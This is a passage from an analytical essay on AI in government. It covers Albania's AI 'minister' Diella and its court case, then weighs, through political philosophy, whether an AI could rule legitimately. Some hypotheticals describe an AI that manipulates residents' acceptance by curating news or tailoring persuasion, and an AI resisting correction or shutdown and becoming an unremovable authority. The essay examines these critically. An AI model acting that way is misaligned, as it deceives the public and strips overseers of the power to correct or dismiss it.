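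A separate dispute concerns the avatar's face and voice, which belong to the Albanian actor Anila Bisha. According to her court filing, she signed a contract in December 2024 that let the government use them for one year, for the e-Albania assistant only. She says nobody told her about the ministerial role. She sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the company that helped make the avatar for one million euros in damages. The government says the claim has no basis. Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* reports that the Administrative Court refused to suspend the avatar while the case continued.

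Bisha has said that strangers call her "Minister Diella" and that people who dislike the prime minister now hate her too. Her experience suggests that some Albanians see the avatar as Rama's representative and not as a neutral machine, though it is one person's account.

Many Albanians use the assistant. The government's website, quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, counted 972,000 interactions by September 2025. The later procurement video reported over three million, along with more than 160,000 documents issued with the assistant's help. These figures, all from the government, are evidence that people will ask a chatbot for a certificate, but they don't show whether those people think it should award road contracts.

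### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine Democratic Party members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that had no basis in the constitution or the law.

The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its full reasons on 9 November. Its finding that Diella is a tool and not an office-holder, which news reports have emphasised, was only one of three grounds. In its statement, printed in full in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court considered three of its powers under Article 131 of the constitution and found that none covered the case.

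| Power of the court | Why it did not apply |
|---|---|
| To review whether general rules made by state bodies comply with the constitution | The decrees addressed one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules |
| To settle disputes between state bodies over their powers | The 39 members were not a party to such a dispute, and it did not directly affect any power of theirs |
| To review whether constitutional office-holders are eligible and properly chosen | Diella is not an office-holder |

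The court never decided whether an AI may be a minister. On the third ground, it described Diella, the virtual minister, as an AI program that is not a person in law and cannot act independently. The judgment, quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), adds that Diella is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility. The rules about who can be a minister therefore do not apply to it.

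Opposition members had argued that Diella could not be a minister because it was not a person. The court agreed that it was not a person, but concluded that there was therefore no appointment to review, so the challenge failed. If Rama had chosen a human who did not meet the conditions for office, the court could presumably have reviewed the choice.

The majority also set out principles for public bodies' use of AI. Powers come from the constitution and the law, and using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace them. Responsibility always stays with the body or official that holds the power by law. Radio Nacional (2026) lists further conditions, including a clear legal basis, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

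Under these principles, if a program chose the winner of a tender, the decision would still legally be that of the official with the power to award the contract, who could not blame the program for a bad choice. The human oversight requirement is meant to prevent token review, though the court did not specify how much the official must do.

The court did not test any actual use of Diella against these principles, and the decrees remain in force. One judge agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped after finding that the decrees set no general rules. He warned that ruling on questions the members had not raised could make it harder for others to bring those questions to court, because the court might treat them as already settled.

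Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026), they thought the court should have examined the substance of the complaint, because a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They also thought that presenting Diella as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised, so it was more than a political choice or a matter of image.

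The majority and the dissenters disagreed mainly about whether a title matters when it carries no legal power. In the majority's view, the decrees did not change anyone's powers. This is a coherent reading of the law, but a title can still affect whom the public blames. Like the participants in the Chinese experiment on administrative errors, Albanians who believe that a machine awards contracts may hold the prime minister less responsible for a corrupt one, even though the law makes him answerable for the system. The government's website has listed Diella in the first row of the cabinet, beside Rama.

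### Advisers and agents in the United Arab Emirates

In February 2026 Diella won an award for government innovation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, which had received more than 1,500 submissions. The United Arab Emirates, which hosted the summit, had announced in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies from January 2026. In September 2026 it introduced a Cabinet AI Advisor. It also plans to move half of government operations to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

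The plan for agents may matter more to residents than the adviser in the cabinet. Ministers can freely ignore advice, but a resident whose permit application goes to an agent has to accept the result unless an official can change it. An agent that only collects documents has little power, while one that refuses applications could have as much as the Australian algorithm that sets funding for home care. The share of operations a government hands to agents is therefore a poor measure of their authority.

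Voters in the United Arab Emirates have little say in how the country is governed. The hereditary rulers of the seven emirates choose the president, who appoints the prime minister. Half the members of the Federal National Council, an advisory assembly, are elected by voters whom the rulers select. Political parties are illegal, so no opposition group could challenge the government in parliament and in court as the Albanian Democrats did.

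Little is known about what residents think of these systems. In international surveys, people in the Emirates usually report more trust in AI than Europeans or Americans do, but those surveys ask about AI in general. Emirati law also punishes insults to the state and its rulers, which may make people careful about criticising a government project. Nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who cannot vote and often need a job to stay in the country. If they do not complain publicly, they could be satisfied, indifferent or cautious.

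Neither Albania nor the United Arab Emirates has given an AI system final authority over national policy. Albania's government promised an AI system final authority over public tenders, but a court ruled that this power stays with officials. The Emirati cabinet's AI system only advises. AI systems are more likely to have final authority in routine administration, where a system with no title can set a person's benefits and no official can change the result.

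### AI candidates in elections

A few elections have let people vote for something like an AI politician. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama City, in western Tokyo, with posters of a robot and a promise that AI would make policy fairer. He came last of three candidates with about 4,000 votes, or 9%, and his vote fell at later elections. In 2024 the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the British Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve" and received 179 votes. That year Victor Miller, who promised to let a chatbot make his decisions, won about 3% in the primary for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming.

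All three candidates were legally human. If one had won, he would have held the office and could have ignored the AI, so supporters had to trust him as well as the software. The arrangement would have resembled hybrid decision-making.

The results are far below the 51% support for an algorithm in parliament in the 2021 European poll. But small independent candidates usually do badly whatever they promise, so the votes do not measure opposition to AI. The decline in Tama is somewhat more informative because it happened in one city while AI was improving. It is some evidence that better technology alone does not win votes for an AI politician, though the novelty may have worn off or Matsuda may have faced stronger opponents.

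Albania has not held a free vote on Diella. Rama's Socialist Party won the general election four months before he announced the appointment. At the next one, voters will also be judging his record on jobs, taxes and corruption, so the result will not show whether they want an AI minister. A referendum on a specific power, such as letting software choose the winners of public tenders, would be a clearer test if voters knew who would control the software and how they could take the power back.

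## Whether an AI could govern legitimately

A referendum could show that voters want an AI to hold power, but it would not settle whether the AI had the right to rule. That right depends partly on the kind of power the AI would hold.

- **Delegated role.** A human body gives the AI a defined task, reviews its work, and can change or withdraw its powers. Parliaments treat central banks in roughly this way when they let them set interest rates.
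- **Final authority.** The AI's decisions stand, and no human body can overrule it, change its powers or dismiss it.

Whether an AI could govern legitimately depends on whether people can take the power back in practice, whatever the law says. An AI with delegated power would become a final authority if the state could no longer work without it. The philosopher Ted Lechterman notes in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that few people have argued for handing all political power to machines. That case is still useful to consider because some arguments for delegating power to an AI fail when nobody can dismiss it.

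### Authority as a service

The best argument that an AI could rightfully give people orders comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority helps people do what they already have reason to do.

Raz's theory concerns practical authority, which Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes from theoretical authority. A weather forecaster has theoretical authority, because her forecast gives people a reason to believe that a storm is coming. A harbour master who closes the port has practical authority, because his order gives captains a reason to stay in. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, finds three clear conditions for practical authority in Raz's work. Applied to an AI,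 they give this argument:

1. People should act on the reasons that apply to them.
2. An authority is normally justified if people would act on those reasons better by following its directives than by deciding for themselves (the normal justification thesis).
3. This holds only for matters on which it is more important to act well than to decide for oneself (the independence condition).
4. The authority must also work out its directives from the reasons that already apply to the people it directs (the dependence thesis).
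5. On some matters, an AI could meet all these conditions.
6. On those matters, an AI could therefore have legitimate authority.

The argument does not require the authority to be human or elected, and consent plays little part in it. Kirby explains that, for Raz, consent can legitimize only an authority that almost meets the conditions without it.

Suppose farmers along a river must decide each week whether to pump water. Pumping in a wet week helps their crops, but pumping in a dry week ruins the farms downstream. An AI that monitors the whole river makes the right decision in 90 weeks out of 100. Rosa, a farmer who sees only her own stretch, makes the right decision in 60. They disagree in 40 weeks, and the AI is right in 35 of those. Rosa already has reason to water her crops and to spare her neighbours, and she would act on both reasons better by obeying the AI.

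Rosa could do worse if she overruled the AI whenever she felt sure it was wrong. Suppose she feels sure in ten of the 40 weeks and is right in three. Overruling the AI then gains three good decisions and loses seven, so her total falls from 90 to 86. This is why Raz holds that a legitimate order replaces a person's own weighing of the case rather than adding one more reason to it. If Rosa could usually tell when the AI was wrong, it would have no such authority over her in those weeks.

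### How far an AI could meet Raz's conditions

Whether an AI satisfies the normal justification thesis is partly a question of fact, and software already predicts better than people in some fields. Managing a river is an easy case to judge, because everyone can see afterwards whether the farms downstream had water. It is harder to judge whether people act better under a particular tax system, because they disagree about what a tax system should achieve.

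The dependence thesis raises a different problem, because an AI may weigh reasons as its developer trained it to. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports an experiment that tested four language models with versions of the trolley problem, in which saving five people means that one other person dies. In versions that involved pushing someone off a bridge or giving up a patient, Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice the one person, while Gemini, Llama and Mistral were quite willing. Telling the models to follow a different moral theory changed Gemini's answers readily and Llama's hardly at all. A government that chose one of these models to help make rules would also be choosing moral views that its citizens had not discussed.

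The independence condition would limit the authority of even an AI that weighed reasons perfectly. Raz values autonomy, meaning that people partly create their own lives through their projects, commitments and relationships. An AI might predict better than Rosa whether she would be happier as a nurse or with a different husband, but she has reason to make these choices herself.

It is less clear whether a community has a similar reason to make its own laws. Raz defends democracy mainly because it tends to produce good decisions, so his theory does not reserve lawmaking for elected people on principle. Someone who thinks a community shapes its common life much as a person shapes her own would extend the independence condition to constitutions. Most participants in the 2026 Global Dialogue seemed to take that view when they said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

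Under Raz's theory, authority can also vary by person and subject. An AI's authority may bind Rosa but not a hydrologist who knows the river better than the AI does, and it may cover water but not schools. This suits a delegated AI with a narrow mandate, but it gives little support to a final authority, which would have power over everyone on every subject and would itself decide which choices to leave to people.

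Raz later added that an authority's legitimacy must be knowable to its subjects, arguing that otherwise they could not reliably act better by following it. Kirby points out that other parts of Raz's work seem not to require this, such as his discussion of a government that acts on true beliefs about the good life while its citizens hold false ones. Kirby concludes that Raz must choose between the two positions. If people need not have reliable beliefs about who is legitimate, they can be bound to obey a ruler they have no reason to trust, and they no longer rely on their own judgement in accepting it. Philosophers still disagree about the condition itself, which Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

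If an authority is legitimate only when people can know that it is, an AI could have legitimate authority only over matters where people can test its performance. A farmer can compare harvests before and after an AI takes charge of a river. But people today could not check the record of an AI whose climate or pension policies take 50 years to show results.

### Expertise and the right to give orders

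The philosopher David Estlund objects to epistocracy, or rule by those who know most, because knowing best does not give anyone authority over others. A cardiologist may be right that her neighbour should stop eating butter, but she can't order him to stop. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* sets out the reasoning that Estlund rejects. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some group is better at finding good outcomes, then giving that group power would make decisions more legitimate. The same argument could be made for giving power to an AI.

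A follower of Raz can reply that the cardiologist also fails Raz's test, which gives authority only to those whose orders do some good that advice could not. What to eat is the neighbour's own business, and he can take her advice without taking orders. On the river, though, advice may not be enough, because each farmer needs to know that the others will stop pumping too.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) accepts that good results count in a ruler's favour but denies that they are sufficient. He asks three questions about any power to govern: what it is used for, how it is exercised, and who exercises it. Using power wisely addresses only the first. Even a wise ruler who follows proper procedures must be authorised by the political community, in Lazar's view through democratic processes.

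A delegated AI could be authorised to govern, because its power would come from the parliament that appointed it. Its expertise would only be the reason for the appointment. An AI with final authority would need an authorisation that people could never withdraw. Lazar compares authorisation to consent, which people can take back, so a vote to hand over power permanently would be a doubtful kind of authorisation. It would also bind people not yet born.

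Defenders of AI rule could draw a reply from Estlund's own theory. He argues that someone can have authority over a person who has refused consent, if the refusal was wrong. When a flight attendant gives instructions after a plane crash, an uninjured passenger cannot escape the duty to help by saying that he never agreed to take orders. A defender could say that refusing an AI's rule would be equally wrong if the AI would save millions of lives. But the flight attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends with the emergency, so the example at most supports temporary powers for a particular purpose.

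The reply also assumes that people can agree on what the AI should aim for. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers the case where nobody knows which moral norms are correct, or how to find out. A ruler then can't justify its power by saying that it follows the right norms. Democratic approaches try to justify that power instead by giving everyone affected a say in choosing the norms. This would allow an AI to carry out what people have chosen, but not to choose on their behalf.

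The case for rule by experts assumes that experts make better decisions than the public, which may be false for human experts. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites Hélène Landemore's argument that a large and varied group deliberating together makes better decisions than a few able individuals. Rost points out that the argument concerns people who think in broadly similar ways, so it may not apply to an AI with very different abilities. Estlund's objection would still stand even if the AI made better decisions than any assembly.

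### Reasons the public can know

Danaher argued in 2016 that growing reliance on complex algorithms threatens legitimacy. He holds that legitimate decisions must allow people to take part in them and comprehend them, and that complex algorithms make both harder. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure how people take part in decisions, even if humans still hold every office.

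Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. Its software stores each item wherever there is shelf space, so a book may sit next to a kettle, and workers can find things only by following the software's directions. They understand why the warehouse works this way, but they could not run it themselves. He thinks something similar could happen gradually in government. People would keep adopting systems that worked well, until nobody could follow how those systems reached decisions.

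On one view, an AI system can govern legitimately only if people can examine and criticise the factors it uses. Knowing its general purpose, such as catching tax evaders, is not enough. Some democratic theorists add that a public decision must connect the facts of a case to laws that the legislature has passed. A prediction that someone resembles past offenders may be accurate without making that connection.

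Lazar requires that reasonably competent citizens be able to work out whether those in power hold it rightfully and use it properly. Suppose a town uses software to appoint 100 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a resident to pick up some rubbish. Even if the stranger is a constable, she cannot prove it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. He therefore considers publicity part of what makes power legitimate, and thinks officials owe an explanation to the whole community as well as to the person affected. They can meet this duty by explaining how a system works and need not explain every decision.

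*Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) doubts that the most powerful AI systems could meet even this standard, because they are so hard to understand, and asks what authorises companies to build them at all. Abiri, who treats legitimacy as a matter of public belief, is more hopeful that institutions can make up for some opacity. Abiri suggests institutions publish stable principles stating a system's aims and what it will not do, explain important decisions in plain language, and offer review.

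Engel thinks the workings of a brain are at least as hard to see as those of a language model, but adds that people have had thousands of years to learn how to deal with other people. For example, they know that a judge may favour a friend, and they have rules that keep her off the friend's case. Nobody yet has comparable experience of how an AI ruler would go wrong.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies directly to Danaher, arguing that opacity is not wrong in itself. Secrecy makes a human government illegitimate because it leads the government to violate the public's rights and its own duties. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so the usual standards apply to them with less force. The paper concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a better explanation of why it is illegitimate, not that it is legitimate.

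This reply is weak for a delegated AI, because the ministers who use the system still have duties to the public. It also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to defend an AI with final authority. A flood has no duties either, and nobody thinks it has a right to the fields it covers. If an AI cannot have duties to the people it rules, it is doubtful that it can have a right to rule them.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that technical disclosure gives power mainly to experts, many of whom work for private companies. Pamuk also warns that counterfactual explanations can make people depend on the state's advice about how to get a better result. If a child protection system told parents to move house or start medical treatment to keep their child, they would have little choice but to obey, without knowing why it would help. Pamuk wants officials to justify a system as a whole, including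 how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that the public has settled politically.

Ministers could justify a delegated AI's decisions without understanding every calculation. To justify the British exam algorithm of 2020, for example, they would have had to argue openly that steady national results were worth lowering some strong pupils' grades. An AI with final authority could justify its own policies just as clearly, but no independent body would have the power to find out whether its stated reasons were the real ones.

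### Equal standing

Some philosophers defend democracy because it treats people as equals, whatever the quality of its decisions. Thomas Christiano argues that people must be able to see that their institutions treat them as equals. People disagree about justice, make mistakes and tend to favour their own interests, so a ruler's sincere belief that it treats everyone as equals is not enough. Niko Kolodny thinks that people have a claim not to be subordinate to others in a social hierarchy, and that an equal chance to influence political decisions protects them from this.

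An AI ruler is an unusual case for Kolodny's argument. If Anna makes every decision in a village, the other villagers rank below her, but having an AI make those decisions would leave no villager ranked above another. Someone worried only about ranks among people might even prefer the AI.

The egalitarian case for an AI ruler works only if no person controls the AI and the AI has no judgement or interests of its own. Somebody has to build and update the AI, and that person may then rank above everyone else. Lazar gives the example of COMPAS, the risk score that American courts use. The head of the company behind it could affect bail decisions in dozens of places by telling engineers to use a different definition of fairness. If the AI were instead so independent that no person controlled it, and it had judgement and interests of its own, people might well be subordinate to it in the way that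 Kolodny fears.

Even then, Christiano's concern would remain, because the villagers could not see whether the AI gave their interests equal weight. Lazar says that people who cannot tell whether they are being treated as equals are not being treated as equals. The villagers would also have lost their collective control over how they live, and would be equal only in that none of them had a say.

To give everyone a say, the physicist César Hidalgo has proposed that each citizen have an AI agent that knows her political preferences and negotiates laws with other citizens' agents. Lechterman objects that real power would lie with the experts who designed the agents, and that the only legitimate way to authorise those experts would probably be to vote for them, which would give citizens representatives again.

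Republican philosophers, who define freedom as not being under anyone's arbitrary power, have a related objection. Philip Pettit argues that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he wanted. Rost applies this to a superintelligent AI with limited but binding powers and concludes that better institutions cannot solve the problem while the AI remains so much more capable than the people meant to control it. This conclusion also affects the delegated role, but only if the AI is that capable. An AI that people can understand and dismiss would not be their master, and each citizen could have an equal vote on whether to keep it.

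### Who answers for a decision

According to the political scientist Mark Bovens, an accountable official must make her actions visible, justify them to some forum, and face consequences if she has acted badly. An AI could do the first two, at least in form, by keeping complete records and answering questions at any time. Imposing consequences is harder. A government can retrain an AI or withdraw its powers, which protects the public from further mistakes. But people also use punishment to condemn a wrong, and it is unclear whether they can condemn something that may have no conscience and nothing to lose.

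In the delegated role, the official who holds the legal power can face the consequences, as under the Albanian ruling on Diella. This is satisfactory if the official can change the system. In the final role, nobody could impose consequences on the AI unless it let them. Computer scientists call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with people who correct it or shut it down. Rost notes that researchers don't yet know whether they can guarantee this in a system capable of resisting. Even if an AI were perfectly corrigible, it would still be unclear who could order its shutdown, and whoever could would hold the final authority.

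Accountability also depends on officials who disagree with each other. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state needs this internal resistance, and that the framers of the American constitution took it for granted because only humans could staff a government. A president who wants to do something illegal needs thousands of people to carry it out, and some may refuse. AI agents that always obeyed would remove this protection.

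This is a serious objection to the delegated role because it concerns the human who gives the orders. It applies least to an AI that sets interest rates and most to AI systems that do the work of police, tax inspectors and prosecutors. But Robodebt showed that human resistance is unreliable. A state could also give different AI systems to different bodies, and let courts and auditors use theirs to check the government's. That would preserve some resistance, provided that one company had not built them all.

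### Acceptance that a ruler produces

Even if nearly everyone accepted an AI's rule, that would not necessarily answer these objections. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) warn in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance. Acceptance can still be relevant to the right to rule. On some theories, consent confers that right, and on Raz's view, widespread satisfaction could be evidence that an authority is serving people well. But acceptance can count as consent or as evidence only if it comes about in the right way.

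The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a state owes each person it coerces a justification that makes sense to her. He added that her acceptance of the justification does not count if the coercive power being justified produced that acceptance. Otherwise, a regime could become legitimate by brainwashing its critics. One way to test this is to ask whether people would still accept the power if they understood how they came to accept it.

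Suppose three towns on the river are satisfied with the AI that controls their water.

- In Aldby, people have compared harvests from before and after, using figures that the farmers collected themselves.
- In Borley, the AI also writes the local news, and it leaves out the weeks in which farms ran dry.
- In Carrow, the AI talks to each resident every day and gives only true arguments for its rule, choosing the ones most likely to persuade that person.

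Acceptance in Aldby passes the test, but acceptance in Borley fails because people there would feel deceived if they learned what the AI had left out. Carrow is a harder case. Nobody has lied to its residents, and the test cannot rule out all influence by those in power, because every state teaches children to respect its institutions. But true arguments can mislead when one side selects them all. Acceptance in Carrow would count for more if opponents of the AI could reach residents just as easily, and if people kept their opinions after hearing both sides.

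The Carrow example is plausible. Lazar cites an experiment in which a language model with built-in opinions shifted the views of people who used it to write. Engel observes that governments have always managed public perceptions, and that AI would let them personalise the message. An AI that tailored its messages to each citizen's fears could become popular without governing any better. Its approval ratings would then be weak evidence of its right to rule, and the more persuasive it was, the weaker that evidence would be.

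If an AI fails Williams's test, its popularity does not help justify its rule, but it may still rule rightly. Borley's water may be well managed, and a follower of Raz could defend the AI on that ground. Rejection is equally poor evidence when opponents have produced it with false stories about the AI.

A government that delegates powers to an AI could help keep citizens' support for it independent by forbidding the AI to campaign for its own powers and by leaving the news, schools and opinion polls to others. If the AI were the final authority, no one could enforce such a ban. Even if it behaved perfectly, citizens could not be sure that their loyalty was their own.

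### Loyalty that survives unwelcome decisions

Any government sometimes has to make decisions that people dislike, so acceptance that depends on pleasing them will not last. In the 1960s, the political scientist David Easton distinguished two kinds of support. Specific support is satisfaction with what an institution delivers. Diffuse support is a more general loyalty, which he described as a store of goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. A farmer who likes an AI that allocates river water because it has never cut off her supply gives it specific support. Whether she also gives it diffuse support would become clear only if it cut her supply in a dry year.

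An experiment that Engel describes suggests that it can be hard to tell whether people value participation for itself or for the results it brings them. Participants earned money through a tedious task and paid 30% of it in tax, which went to charities. They were willing to pay extra for rules that gave them more influence over which charity received the money, and they paid their tax more honestly when they had more influence. Because most participants believed, correctly, that others would choose charities they liked themselves, Engel concluded that they valued participation mainly as a way of getting the result they wanted, rather than out of loyalty to a participatory system.

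Researchers have studied loyalty to courts more than loyalty to any other unelected body. They measure it by asking, for example, whether people would do away with the US Supreme Court if it kept making decisions that most people disagreed with. In December 2000 the court stopped the recount of presidential votes in Florida, which gave George W. Bush the election. Al Gore said he strongly disagreed with the ruling but accepted it. James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Lester Spence surveyed Americans a few months later and found little damage to the court's standing. People already loyal to the court judged the ruling more favorably.

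Public goodwill toward a court has limits. After the U.S. Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, surveys found that loyalty to it had fallen, mostly among people who opposed the ruling. One unwelcome decision may do little harm, but people who come to believe they will always lose have less reason to remain loyal.

Gibson and Caldeira also compared national high courts and found that older courts tended to have more loyal publics, perhaps because people gradually build up good experiences of them. In a later experiment, Gibson and colleagues found that people who had seen images of robes, gavels and court buildings were more willing to accept a ruling that disappointed them. Public loyalty to a court may therefore also come partly from the court's own symbols, which should worry anyone who applies Williams's test. An AI could acquire similar symbols or design more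 effective ones.

Central banks show how an unelected body can survive decisions that hurt people. In 1981 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised short-term interest rates to almost 20% to stop inflation. Unemployment passed 10% the next year, and angry builders posted the bank pieces of timber they could no longer use. Congress criticised the bank but left its powers in place, and inflation fell from over 13% in 1980 to about 3% in 1983. The case shows that politicians kept the arrangement, but it is not evidence that the public was loyal to the bank. The results also came within three years.

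By the early 2010s more people in the euro area distrusted the European Central Bank than trusted it, yet clear majorities still supported the euro. People seem to have judged the currency separately from the bank that managed it. Support for a system can outlast trust in the body that runs it, which would help a state that wanted to keep AI administration but replace a particular AI.

### Keeping consent across generations

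The experience of courts and central banks suggests four conditions for lasting acceptance: the institution has a mandate, the mandate can be revoked, its decisions can be reviewed, and people comply even when decisions go against them. The Bank of England meets all four fairly well. The government sets its inflation target, the governor must explain publicly when inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, and the Treasury can overrule the bank in an extreme emergency with Parliament's approval. People who dislike the target can vote for a party that would change it.

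| Condition | Courts and central banks | Delegated AI | AI as final authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A constitution or law defines the task | A legislature could define it in the same way | The AI could change its own task |
| Revocability | Lawmakers can change their powers, sometimes with great difficulty | Possible while people can still do the work | None |
| Review | Appeals, legislative hearings and published reasons | Human appeals and independent audits | Only by the AI itself |
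| Losers who comply | Losers can seek new laws, judges or targets | Losers can seek a new mandate | Losers can only persuade the AI, obey or resist |

An AI's mandate to govern has to come from a source the public recognises. Abiri describes how Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about posts and gives reasons like a court. Such a body can improve how the company uses its power, but in Abiri's view it can't justify the company having that power. Similarly, an excellent appeals process would not justify an AI governing without a mandate.

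An AI's mandate also weakens over time, because the people who voted for it know what it replaced, while their grandchildren only inherit it. People mostly accept constitutions they never voted for too, but they can amend a constitution. A legislature could make an AI's powers lapse every ten years unless it voted to renew them. Each generation would then have to decide again, though the vote would be a formality if nobody remembered how to govern without the AI.

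Revocability is therefore the hardest condition to preserve. Suppose an agency employs 1,000 people who could do the AI's work by hand, half of them retire each decade, and it replaces none of them. After 30 years, 125 remain. The law still lets the government switch the AI off, but the agency would have too few people to do the work without it. The AI would have become a final authority without anyone deciding that it should, and no court ruling or vote would mark when this happened.

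Review would weaken in the same way. Rost argues that accountability, the power to shut a system down and limits on its scope normally work as independent safeguards, but all depend on people's ability to oversee the system. If an AI became far more capable than its overseers, these safeguards could therefore fail together. Courts and central banks have not faced this problem, because a judge's critics can read her judgment and an economist outside the bank can check its forecasts.

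A state could slow the loss of people's ability to check and dismiss an AI by leaving some decisions to human officials. If the AI decided 90% of cases correctly and the officials 80%, giving the officials one case in ten would lower overall accuracy from 90% to 89%. The state would keep a trained staff and a basis for comparison, so later generations could still check whether the AI did better. Choosing the cases at random would make the comparison fair, but some people would receive a worse decision so that everyone could keep the power to dismiss the AI. Those people would need a right of appeal, and each generation would have to decide whether keeping that power still justified the lower accuracy.
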